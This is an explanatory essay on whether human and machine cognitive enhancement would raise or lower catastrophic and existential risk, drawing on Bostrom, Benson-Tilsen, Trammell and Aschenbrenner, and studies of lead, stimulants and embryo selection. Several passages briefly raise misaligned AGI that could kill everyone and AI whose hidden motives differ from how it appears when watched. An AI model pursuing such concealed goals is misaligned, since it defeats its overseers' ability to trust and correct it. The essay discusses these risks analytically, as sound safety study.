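# Cognitive Enhancement and Catastrophic Risk: How Smarter People and Machines Could Make Disaster Less or More Likely

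## What cognitive enhancement is and how it bears on catastrophic risk

Cognitive enhancement is any improvement, lasting or temporary, in how well a person, a group or a machine solves problems by thinking. A cup of coffee counts, and so would a gene edit that produced a generation of exceptional scientists. Cognitive enhancement affects catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, because people need the same abilities to cause such events as to prevent them. Virologists who understand how a virus spreads can use that knowledge to design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed for nearly two decades about whether large improvements in thinking would raise or lower the risk overall, and the debate now covers both human genetics and artificial intelligence.

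### Enhancement, intelligence and IQ

The philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define cognitive enhancement as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind", meaning perception, attention, understanding, memory, and the reasoning that uses these to guide action. Most enhancement in this broad sense is old and ordinary. Schooling, limits on lead in tap water, helmet laws and the folic acid that manufacturers add to cereal all protect or raise mental ability, and Bostrom and Roache know of no public policy that aims to lower it. Drugs, brain implants and genetic engineering are also enhancements, though they attract most of the moral controversy. The border between medicine and enhancement is blurred, since a drug that kept an eighty-year-old's memory at its youthful level would be both.

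Cognitive enhancements differ in how much they improve performance and in how many tasks they help with. Bostrom and Roache report that drugs typically improved scores on laboratory tasks by 10 to 20 percent, whereas memory tricks could improve performance on one narrow kind of task by 1,000 percent or more. The smaller gain may still be more useful, because even a modest improvement in working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once) helps with almost any hard problem. Training to memorise long strings of digits does not make someone better at finding the fault in a reactor design. Nobody knows in advance which problems humanity will have to solve to avoid a disaster, so the debate about catastrophic risk is mostly about broad gains, which are what people mean by raising intelligence.

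Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems when what's lacking is thinking rather than money, stamina or equipment. This definition comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI safety researcher who now campaigns for research on making people more intelligent. He includes mathematics, engineering, judgement, creativity, political charisma and empathy, but excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness. Although empathy and kindness are hard to separate in practice, the definition implies that a person could become far more intelligent without becoming any kinder. The effect on risk would then depend on what that person wanted.

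The "HIA" in the title stands for human intelligence amplification, which covers any method that raises a living person's intelligence or leads to future people being more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, prefers "amplification" to "enhancement" because "enhancement" seems to him to presume an agreed notion of a better human being, which he regards as the core of eugenics (TsviBT, 2026, replying to comments on *New cause area*). Most of the literature still uses "enhancement".

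When researchers need to quantify intelligence, they usually fall back on IQ because it is fairly easy to measure. An IQ score shows where a person ranks relative to a reference population. Test designers set that population's average at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. A person's score is therefore 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations the person is from the average, positive if above and negative if below. The designers fit the scores to a bell curve, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity.

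| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 150 | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |

Benson-Tilsen calls amplification "strong" when the gain is around 30 or 50 IQ points, and describes this as the step from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. That description is generous for a 30-point gain, which would take an average person to a level that one person in 44 already reaches. A 50-point gain would take the same person to a level reached by one in 2,300. The scale cannot reliably measure a 50-point gain for someone who starts at 150. Test publishers calibrate their scores on samples of a few thousand people, which contain perhaps one or two people at 150 and nobody at 200, so a score of 200 is an extrapolation.

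IQ has other limits. It does not measure an amount, so a person with a score of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70. It suits machines badly, because a program can outdo every human expert at one task and fail at another that a child can do. Even for people, it misses much of what Benson-Tilsen counts as intelligence, and he warns that if researchers can raise only what they can measure, they may produce lopsided minds. The scores do track something of value. Bostrom and Roache, who call IQ an imperfect measure, cite studies that link higher cognitive ability to better health, fewer accidents and lower mortality. But those studies compare people whose abilities already differ, so they don't show whether raising someone's score with a drug or a gene edit would bring the same benefits.

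### Catastrophe, AGI and alignment

Catastrophic risk includes disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a pandemic that killed a third of the population but left survivors who could probably rebuild. Existential risk is a narrower category, limited to events that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if it killed few people.

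Writers on enhancement focus on different parts of this range. TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, asks only whether amplification would raise or lower existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Others worry mainly about terrorists with engineered diseases. The same enhancement could lower one of these risks and raise the other, so a conclusion about AI may not hold for catastrophic risk in general.

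The worry about AGI is about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when nobody is watching. That last condition causes much of the difficulty, because designers have to infer from tests how a system will behave elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen assumes that alignment is extremely hard and that an AGI built without it would kill everyone, though other researchers are more hopeful. Much of the recent case for amplification rests on this assumption, so a reader who rejects it has less reason to think that humanity urgently needs smarter people.

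### People, groups and machines

The most familiar kind of cognitive enhancement is of individuals, such as a student who takes a stimulant or, more speculatively, an adult whose parents chose among embryos using genetic predictions. Groups can also improve, even if no member does. Bostrom and Roache call this collective cognition and rank the World Wide Web and e-mail among the most powerful enhancements yet developed. They also include academic peer review and the convention of criticizing arguments rather than the people who make them. Machines improve when engineers give them better algorithms, more data or more computing power. At work, the three kinds of enhancement combine, as when a team of chemists shares an AI system that suggests molecules.

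The same argument covers all three because a solution has the same effect whatever its source. A vaccine works equally well whether a gifted immunologist, a well-run consortium or a computer program designed it, and so does a nerve agent. In each case, extra brainpower matters if a shortage of good thinking was holding the work back. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues, though only for people, that extra brainpower speeds up work that lacks ideas more than work that is waiting for money, legwork or official permission. Enhancement is then good, roughly, if the changes in speed it causes are good on balance. This reasoning also applies to brainpower that isn't biological.

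The three differ in how large the gains can be, how quickly they arrive and how far anyone can trust the result. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a child with amplified intelligence would need 15 to 20 years to become a productive researcher, whereas a company can send improved software to its customers in a day. Trust is more contentious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are AI researchers who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that modestly smarter people would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound human might have entirely different motives. Riccardo Zucco, commenting on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that people are prone to tribalism and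 bias, and that superintelligent humans with bad aims might be more dangerous than a misaligned machine.

### How the question arose

People hoped to improve minds by technical means before they began to dispute the dangers. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963) set out a programme for improving people's ability to understand complex situations and solve the problems in them, with computers as the main tool. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at such work could design still better machines. He called this runaway process an intelligence explosion.

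Catastrophe became central to the discussion between 2008 and 2010. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that as knowledge grew, mass killing required ever fewer people, and that it would be "even worse" if biomedical enhancement sped up that growth (quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*). Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, replied to such worries in 2009 that more intelligent populations would probably discover more dangers and do more about them, though he admitted he did not know whether existential risk would fall. In a magazine article that year, the futurist Jamais Cascio proposed more confidently that humanity could survive the coming decades "by getting smarter" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Is Making Us Smarter*). In 2010 Philippe Verdoux argued that enhancement could help people analyse and control existential risks that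 unaided minds cannot handle because of their complexity or kind.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated enhancement largely as a way of speeding up the arrival of both protective and dangerous technologies, and examined when this would raise or lower the total risk. Yudkowsky and Soares revived the idea of using enhancement as a defense in 2025. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they propose shutting down the leading AI companies first, then giving enhanced researchers years or decades to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen, who credits Yudkowsky with the idea, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the idea has attracted money from the same billionaires who funded the AI boom.

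### Six routes from thinking to risk

Better thinking can lower catastrophic risk by improving technical safety, risk analysis and cooperation. Technical safety means making dangerous things less dangerous, as when an engineer finds a weak joint in the drawings before anyone builds the bridge. Risk analysis means seeing a danger early and judging its size. TsviBT gives the example of a person with an intuitive feel for exponential growth who looks at the first thousand cases of a new disease and knows at once to be afraid and how soon. Most people are surprised that if cases double every three days, a thousand become a million in a month. Cooperation can also depend on thinking. Farmers who share a river have to work out how much water each can take before it runs dry, and how to check that nobody cheats.

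Cognitive enhancement can raise risk by making harmful actors more capable, bringing dangerous technologies sooner, or leading rivals to start an arms race. A fraudster who writes fluent, well-researched letters will rob more pensioners than a clumsy one, and greater skill also makes people with worse aims more dangerous. Leaded petrol is an example of a dangerous technology that arrived early. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Cars then spread lead, which damages children's brains, through city air for about half a century before the American government began to phase out leaded petrol.

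Private tutoring for an entrance exam with a fixed number of places is an everyday example of an arms race. Once a few families hire tutors, the others feel they must follow, and they all lose money and free afternoons while the school admits as many children as before. States or companies racing to build more powerful weapons or AI systems may skip safety tests to save time, and people outside the race then suffer part of the harm.

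## How faster thinking changes the total risk

Whether cognitive enhancement raises or lowers the total risk depends on which kinds of work it speeds up most and how much danger builds up in the meantime. The best-known analysis is in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### If everything sped up equally

Bostrom imagines a device that accelerates everything. Wars, elections, experiments and asteroid impacts would all happen sooner, but in the same order and with the same results, so humanity's chance of survival would stay the same. Enhancement can therefore change the risk only if it speeds up some things more than others.

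Bostrom next imagines a device that speeds up the large-scale development of society, such as its technology and political institutions, but not the pace of everyday life. Children would still take as long to grow up, but they would live through more inventions and upheavals in that time. He thinks a general rise in human intelligence would probably have this effect.

### State risks and step risks

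Whether anyone should want such a device depends on how each danger relates to time. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition. Bostrom's example is a soldier whose chance of being shot grows with every minute he keeps his head above the parapet. Asteroids and natural pandemics are state risks, and so is nuclear war while rival countries hold the weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the chance of treading on a mine. Building the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might be a step risk that depends mostly on what people had done to prepare.

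Faster development reduces state risk because the world spends fewer years exposed to it, if a safer period follows. Slower development can reduce step risk by leaving more time to prepare. Bostrom judged in 2014 that state risk was fairly low, so that waiting an extra decade would add little danger and might allow much better preparation. He concluded that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how ready humanity is for the dangerous step.

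Some readers doubted that state risk was so low. In *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Kenzi Amodei raised the Great Filter, the hypothesis that some obstacle stops almost all planets from producing a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, the present may be more dangerous than it looks. But it could equally lie in the distant past, such as at the origin of life, so the hypothesis is only weak evidence about the risk in any particular year.

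### Why foresight might gain more than trial and error

Enhancement would give humanity less time to prepare but more ability to use that time. Bostrom thinks that whether time or ability matters more depends on the problem. Suppose scientists one day invent a weapon so destructive that every later war has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be learning to avoid war, which countries may do mainly through long experience, as the members of the European Union did after centuries of fighting each other. If cleverer people would not learn this much faster, enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner.

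Bostrom tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement is desirable as far as the dangers of an intelligence explosion are concerned. If enhancement only sped up research, people would do the same safety work in fewer years, but he expected it to improve the work too. The control problem, his name for the task of keeping a superintelligence safe, seemed to him to need foresight and theory more than experience, since nobody can practise on a real intelligence explosion. Progress on it may depend on extreme intellectual ability, whereas building AI involves a lot of trial and error, so time can make up for a lack of brilliance. A more intelligent society would also probably put more effort into the control problem, because it takes foresight to see that it matters. However the research had gone, more capable people would be in charge at the critical moment, when someone might have to improvise.

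Bostrom wrote before safety researchers could experiment on capable large language models. The more safety work relies on experiments, the weaker his first reason becomes. Researchers still dispute whether enhancement would help alignment as much as it would help make AI more powerful.

TsviBT reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Good outcomes are more specific than bad ones and take more ideas to achieve, so a shortage of ideas should hold them back more. Surgery, for example, takes more knowledge than cutting someone with a knife, and running a nuclear power station takes more than piling up nuclear material until it melts down. The imbalance is greater when people get only one attempt. If a badly designed AGI would kill everyone, its designers can't learn from the failure. Nor can Americans run several governments at once for a century to find out which works best. By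 contrast, someone who wants a powerful AI and doesn't care whether it is safe can fail harmlessly for years and learn something each time.

Extra brainpower would not necessarily go to the work that most needs it. A modest gain in ability could also enable many more people to carry out harmful projects that take few ideas. TsviBT's argument is therefore stronger for alignment, where researchers lack ideas, than for dangers that a small group could cause with existing knowledge.

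### Differential technological development

Bostrom generally advises speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that protection comes first, which he calls differential technological development. A common objection is that steering research is futile because someone will eventually develop any technology that is possible and useful. Bostrom replies that even if this is true, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. For example, a vaccine is worth more before an epidemic than after it. He also notes that scientists who call funding cuts futile almost never say the same of funding increases.

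The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could protect people from advanced nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), but that nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence came first, humanity would face only its dangers, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would face the dangers of both. This supports hurrying to build superintelligence only if it would be equally risky whenever it came, but Bostrom expected that several more decades of safety work would reduce the risk.

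Cognitive enhancement is hard to classify as protective or dangerous because almost all research depends on thinking. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, uses the same principle to argue for slowing enhancement, because it is one path to superintelligence, and against slowing it, because it helps people prepare for superintelligence. Some technologies also tend to lead to others, which Bostrom calls a technology coupling. For example, research on selecting embryos for intelligence would probably make it easier for parents to select for other traits.

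### Which work speeds up, and by how much

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tries to work out the balance by listing the activities that affect the risk from AGI and asking what limits each one. He then considers indirect effects, such as whether an activity attracts gifted people, whether early progress brings in more money, and whether rivals would react to the existence of amplified people. Using this method to look for reasons against amplification, he finds roughly the following.

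| Activity | What mainly holds it back | Likely effect of amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research on new kinds of AI | Difficult ideas | Large speed-up |
| Scaling up AI methods that already work | Money, chips and energy | Smaller direct speed-up, but progress attracts more money and talent |
| Alignment research | Difficult ideas, patience and judgement | Disputed |
| Regulation of AI | Explanation, negotiation and time for people to absorb the danger | Small speed-up |
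| Change in public values | Persuasion and time for reflection | Small speed-up |

Regulation gains little partly because most of today's voters and politicians would not be amplified themselves. Even a modest difference in speed could matter a great deal if, past some threshold, researchers can evade the rules faster than officials can enforce them. Benson-Tilsen compares this with tax evasion and film piracy. But he compiled the list of arguments to try to doubt his own position, and he warns that he does not believe many of them as stated. The method also gives only the direction and rough size of each effect, so it can't show whether several small gains in safety outweigh one large increase in danger.

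### A worked example

A simple model shows how the speeds combine. Suppose that a dangerous transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, lies *T* years ahead. Let *h* be the state risk in each year before it and *q* the step risk of the transition itself. To come through safely, humanity has to survive every year of waiting and then the transition:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *q*)

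Safety work reduces the step risk:

*q* = *q*0 × exp(−*S*/*k*)

Here *q*0 is the step risk if nobody prepares, and *k* sets how much safety work it takes to reduce that risk. *S* is the amount of safety work completed before the transition, measured in years of work at the original pace.

This example uses invented numbers: a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, a wait of 50 years, 50 units of safety work, an initial step risk of 40 percent and *k* = 36, which means every 25 units of work halve the step risk. The wait then carries a risk of 4.9 percent, the transition carries 10.0 percent, and the total is about 14.4 percent. If enhancement shortens the wait to 25 years, the total depends on how much it also speeds up safety work.

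| Speed of safety work | Units completed in 25 years | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 37.5 | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| About 1.7 times (break-even) | 43 | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Three times as fast | 75 | 5.0% | 7.3% |

Safety work can fall slightly behind without raising the total risk, because waiting 25 fewer years removes about half of the state risk. If there were no state risk, safety work would have to double in speed to keep the total from rising. If the state risk were 1 percent a year, halving the wait would lower the total from 45.5 to 37.8 percent even if safety work did not speed up. People who agree about how enhancement affects research can therefore disagree about whether it is safe, because they differ on how dangerous the present is.

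Under the same formula, with safety work at its original pace, postponing the transition from year 50 to year 60 lowers the total risk from 14.4 to 12.9 percent. This fits Bostrom's view that a decade's delay is worthwhile when state risk is low. Further delay helps as long as each extra year of safety work removes more risk than the year adds. With these numbers, it helps until about year 88, when the total risk is 11.6 percent.

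The answer changes if only the lives of people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whereas his 2014 analysis gave equal weight to future generations. For people alive today, old age and disease are also state risks. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years, or roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. With that value for *h*, the worked model favours going ahead at once, despite a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

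Bostrom uses a different model, which also supports launching superintelligence early. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years by stopping ageing. Launching immediately would then give the average person a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance of disaster was below 97 percent. When he allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years of life also tends to lengthen the best delay. These results depend heavily on the assumed cure for ageing, and they don't count the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

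The worked model leaves out a lot. It keeps the yearly risk constant, although enhancement might raise it by making terrorists more capable or lower it by helping doctors spot epidemics earlier. It assumes one unavoidable transition, but there might be several, or governments might refuse to allow any. It also treats all safety work as interchangeable and assumes that people will use what they learn. If a race led companies to skip precautions, the step risk would stay high no matter how much safety work others had done.

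### Growth and existential risk

Economists have built more general models of the same trade-off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the hazard rate, the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe per year, depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level and runs half as much risk there. Adding up the risk over all future levels of technology gives the cumulative risk *X*:

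*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level and d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. The chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is *e*^−*X*. Faster progress reduces *X* whenever *X* is finite. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary speed-up can't raise the risk further. Permanent stagnation at a level with some danger also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would end in catastrophe.

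This result holds only if everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of permanent survival from a positive number to zero. Cognitive enhancement could easily produce this imbalance, since better thinking may speed up invention much more than it speeds up the building of trust between governments.

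Their fuller model adds a planner who can give up some consumption to make the world safer:

δ = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β

The constant *c* sets the overall level of danger, and *x* is actual consumption as a share of possible consumption. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly limiting consumption reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on protection. While people are poor, the planner lets them consume everything and the danger rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the danger eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

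Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure this with a parameter, γ, which has to be above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. In their simulation, which puts today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of permanent survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, but a slight increase in the danger of some later step could cancel this small benefit.

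Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the danger of developing new technologies, as distinct from having them. They let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, two risky experiments are as dangerous together as one after the other, so speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is higher, hurrying adds risk. Once a planner has begun to spend on safety, the break-even value of ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. This tolerance for speed depends partly on assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which is true of testing wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

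The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* is that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate could still be lower than the present one, because faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, quotes a passage that includes this condition, so it goes too far when it concludes that caution should mean steering growth and never slowing it.

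The assumption that governments choose the best policy is harder to defend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, a commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can drive a country to pay for dangerous technology however rich it is. Countries would then spend more on weapons as well as on safety as they grew richer.

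According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model links the hazard rate directly to technology, which addresses that objection but not the one about policy.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion using a model without safety spending. In this model, AI accelerates economic growth, and extinction risk rises with consumption. When extra consumption loses value quickly, with the equivalent of γ above 1, a planner would almost never choose to have the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires the same condition for long-term survival. People who care little about further consumption will spend heavily on safety if they can, and otherwise refuse the growth.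 The case for acceleration therefore depends on whether richer societies can and will buy safety.

### The reversal test

TsviBT offers a much shorter argument, which he calls a three-line proof, though he admits it isn't really one. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The argument is based on Bostrom's reversal test, which is meant to expose status quo bias. Someone who opposes increasing a quantity has to say whether decreasing it would be better and, if not, why the present amount is best.

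The first line is less obvious than it sounds. A species not smart enough to invent nuclear weapons would face only natural dangers, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these have less than one chance in 870,000 of wiping out humanity in a given year. They assume that today's hazard rate is at least 870 times higher. But people have already invented the weapons, and losing intelligence now would leave them with the same arsenals and less ability to manage them. A loss of intelligence could still delay the danger from technologies that don't exist yet, including AGI, for a long time. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless might therefore reject the first line, although Benson-Tilsen accepts it despite his own pessimism.

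The main reply to the second line of argument is that the present level of intelligence may be safest because institutions have adapted to it. Benson-Tilsen raises this possibility himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Society has some ability to teach people values, detect lies and punish rule-breaking, but it developed these skills with people of roughly today's intelligence. Much more intelligent people might get around all of them. Similarly, builders make doorways to fit the people who live in a town, so if people suddenly became taller, many would hit their heads, even if the old height was not ideal.

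But institutions can adapt, just as builders can make taller doorways, so the reply is a better argument against sudden enhancement than against enhancement in general. TsviBT adds that reforming society is itself a hard intellectual problem, which smarter people might be better at solving, though they would still need time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force the world to handle major decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to, with no time for slow trial and error. Genetic enhancement would give more warning, since the first enhanced children would still have to grow up.

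## Ways of enhancing human and machine minds

In late 2026, machine minds are improving much faster than human ones. Most methods that a healthy person can use add a few IQ points at most, and the methods that might produce people far beyond today's range of intelligence are still proposals.

### Lead, iodine and schooling

The cheapest cognitive gains come from preventing damage to the brain. Lead harms a growing brain partly because it mimics calcium, which nerve cells use to send signals. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled seven long-running studies with 1,333 children. Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored almost four IQ points lower than similar children with 2.4 micrograms. A further rise to 30 micrograms was associated with a loss of only about three more points, so small exposures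 do a large share of the harm. The evidence is observational because researchers cannot ethically give children lead.

Treating children after they have been exposed to lead doesn't seem to reverse the harm to their thinking. In a trial that Rogan and colleagues published in 2001, 780 young children with raised lead levels took either a drug that draws lead out of the blood or a placebo. The drug lowered their lead levels but didn't improve their scores on tests of thinking.

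Iodine deficiency harms the brain before birth, because the thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide the brain's growth. Qian and colleagues (2005) pooled Chinese studies and found that children in severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than children in areas with enough iodine. Iodised salt prevents this for a few cents per person per year. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that nearly two billion people still got too little iodine, though most had a milder deficiency and probably lost fewer points.

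School also raises intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They used only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter pupils to stay in school longer, such as studies of countries that raised the school-leaving age. Each extra year of education added between one and five IQ points, depending on the study design. It is less clear whether school improves general problem-solving or specific skills that help on tests.

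A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, raises IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that anything could beat it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such work should be a high priority if the figure is right. But the gains from removing lead end once it is gone, and he wants more people at the very top of the IQ range, where clean water and iodized salt make little difference.

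### Stimulant drugs

Healthy people who want to concentrate sometimes take modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, or methylphenidate and amphetamines, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder. These drugs act on dopamine and other chemical messengers involved in alertness and motivation. They work within hours and wear off within a day or so. Kredlow and colleagues (2019) pooled placebo-controlled trials of modafinil in healthy adults and found an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, equivalent to 1.5 IQ points.

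Most such trials use short tests of memory or attention, but Bowman and colleagues (2023) used a harder task in *Not so smart?*. They gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine or a placebo on different days, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was which. The volunteers then had to choose the most valuable set of objects they could put in an imaginary knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, but the sets they chose were worth less, apparently because they moved objects in and out more haphazardly. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

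This was one small trial with one kind of puzzle. Still, choosing a good combination under a limit is more like planning a research project than quickly pressing a button is. The volunteers' extra effort could also easily have convinced them that the pills were working.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in the laboratory and usually end up with several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then transfer the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

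expected gain = *E*(*n*) × √(*V* ÷ 2) × 15

Here *n* is the number of embryos and *V* is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score explains. *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws, it is 1.54. If the score explains 33 percent of the variance, the gain from choosing among ten embryos is 1.54 × √0.165 × 15, or about 9 IQ points. If it explains 10 percent, the gain is about 5 points.

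The formula halves *V* because the embryos are siblings. Their scores cluster around the average of their parents' scores and differ only because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, half of the variance in scores comes from differences between couples and half from differences among siblings. A couple choosing among their own embryos can select only on the differences among siblings.

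| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 19.7 |

Each additional embryo helps less, because it has to beat the best so far. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay that favours genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 10.5 points from 100 embryos and only one point more from 200. Better scores also bring diminishing returns, since the gain grows with the square root of the variance they explain.

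Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they assumed that a couple's embryos would differ with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, so the best of ten would be 11.5 points above a random one. In the formula above, this corresponds to a score that explains half of all variance in IQ. Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated about 9 points, assuming that common genetic variants can explain only a third of the variance. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

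### How well the scores work

The first realistic test gave a much smaller estimate. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a genetic score that explained 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ in a group of young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average. The best of five, a more typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

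Scores have improved since then, and companies now sell them. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that one seller, Herasight, expects a gain of about six points from choosing among five embryos. By the formula, that requires a score that explains about 24 percent of the variance. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues, based on comparisons between siblings, that no such score could explain more than 14 percent. At 14 percent, the gain would be between four and five points with five embryos, or about six points with ten.

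Much of this disagreement is over how to handle measurement error. A short reasoning test is a noisy measure of ability, which makes any genetic score look weaker than it is. Without a correction, Herasight's score explains about 13 percent of the variance when its researchers compare siblings, just under the supposed ceiling. Their higher figure comes from correcting for this noise, which is reasonable in principle because a child's genes affect ability rather than luck on the day of the test. But the result depends on an estimate of how noisy the test was, and the company keeps its method for calculating the score secret, so outsiders can't check the score itself.

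Comparing siblings matters because a genetic score can reflect family circumstances as well as biology. If people with many years of education share certain variants and also raise children in homes full of books, a score built from the general population will count some of the books' effect as an effect of the variants. Siblings share a home, so a difference in their scores can't reflect that kind of difference in upbringing.

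Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European participants in the original studies. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to occur alongside others that do, and these pairings vary between populations. In Herasight's tests on American children, the score kept about two thirds of its effect among African Americans and about 60 percent among East Asian Americans. The expected gain from selection falls in the same proportion.

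The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby. But that embryo may not survive freezing, the second-best may fail to implant, and a pregnancy may end in miscarriage. Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients using the best score available in 2016. A gain of about 3 points from ten embryos shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7.

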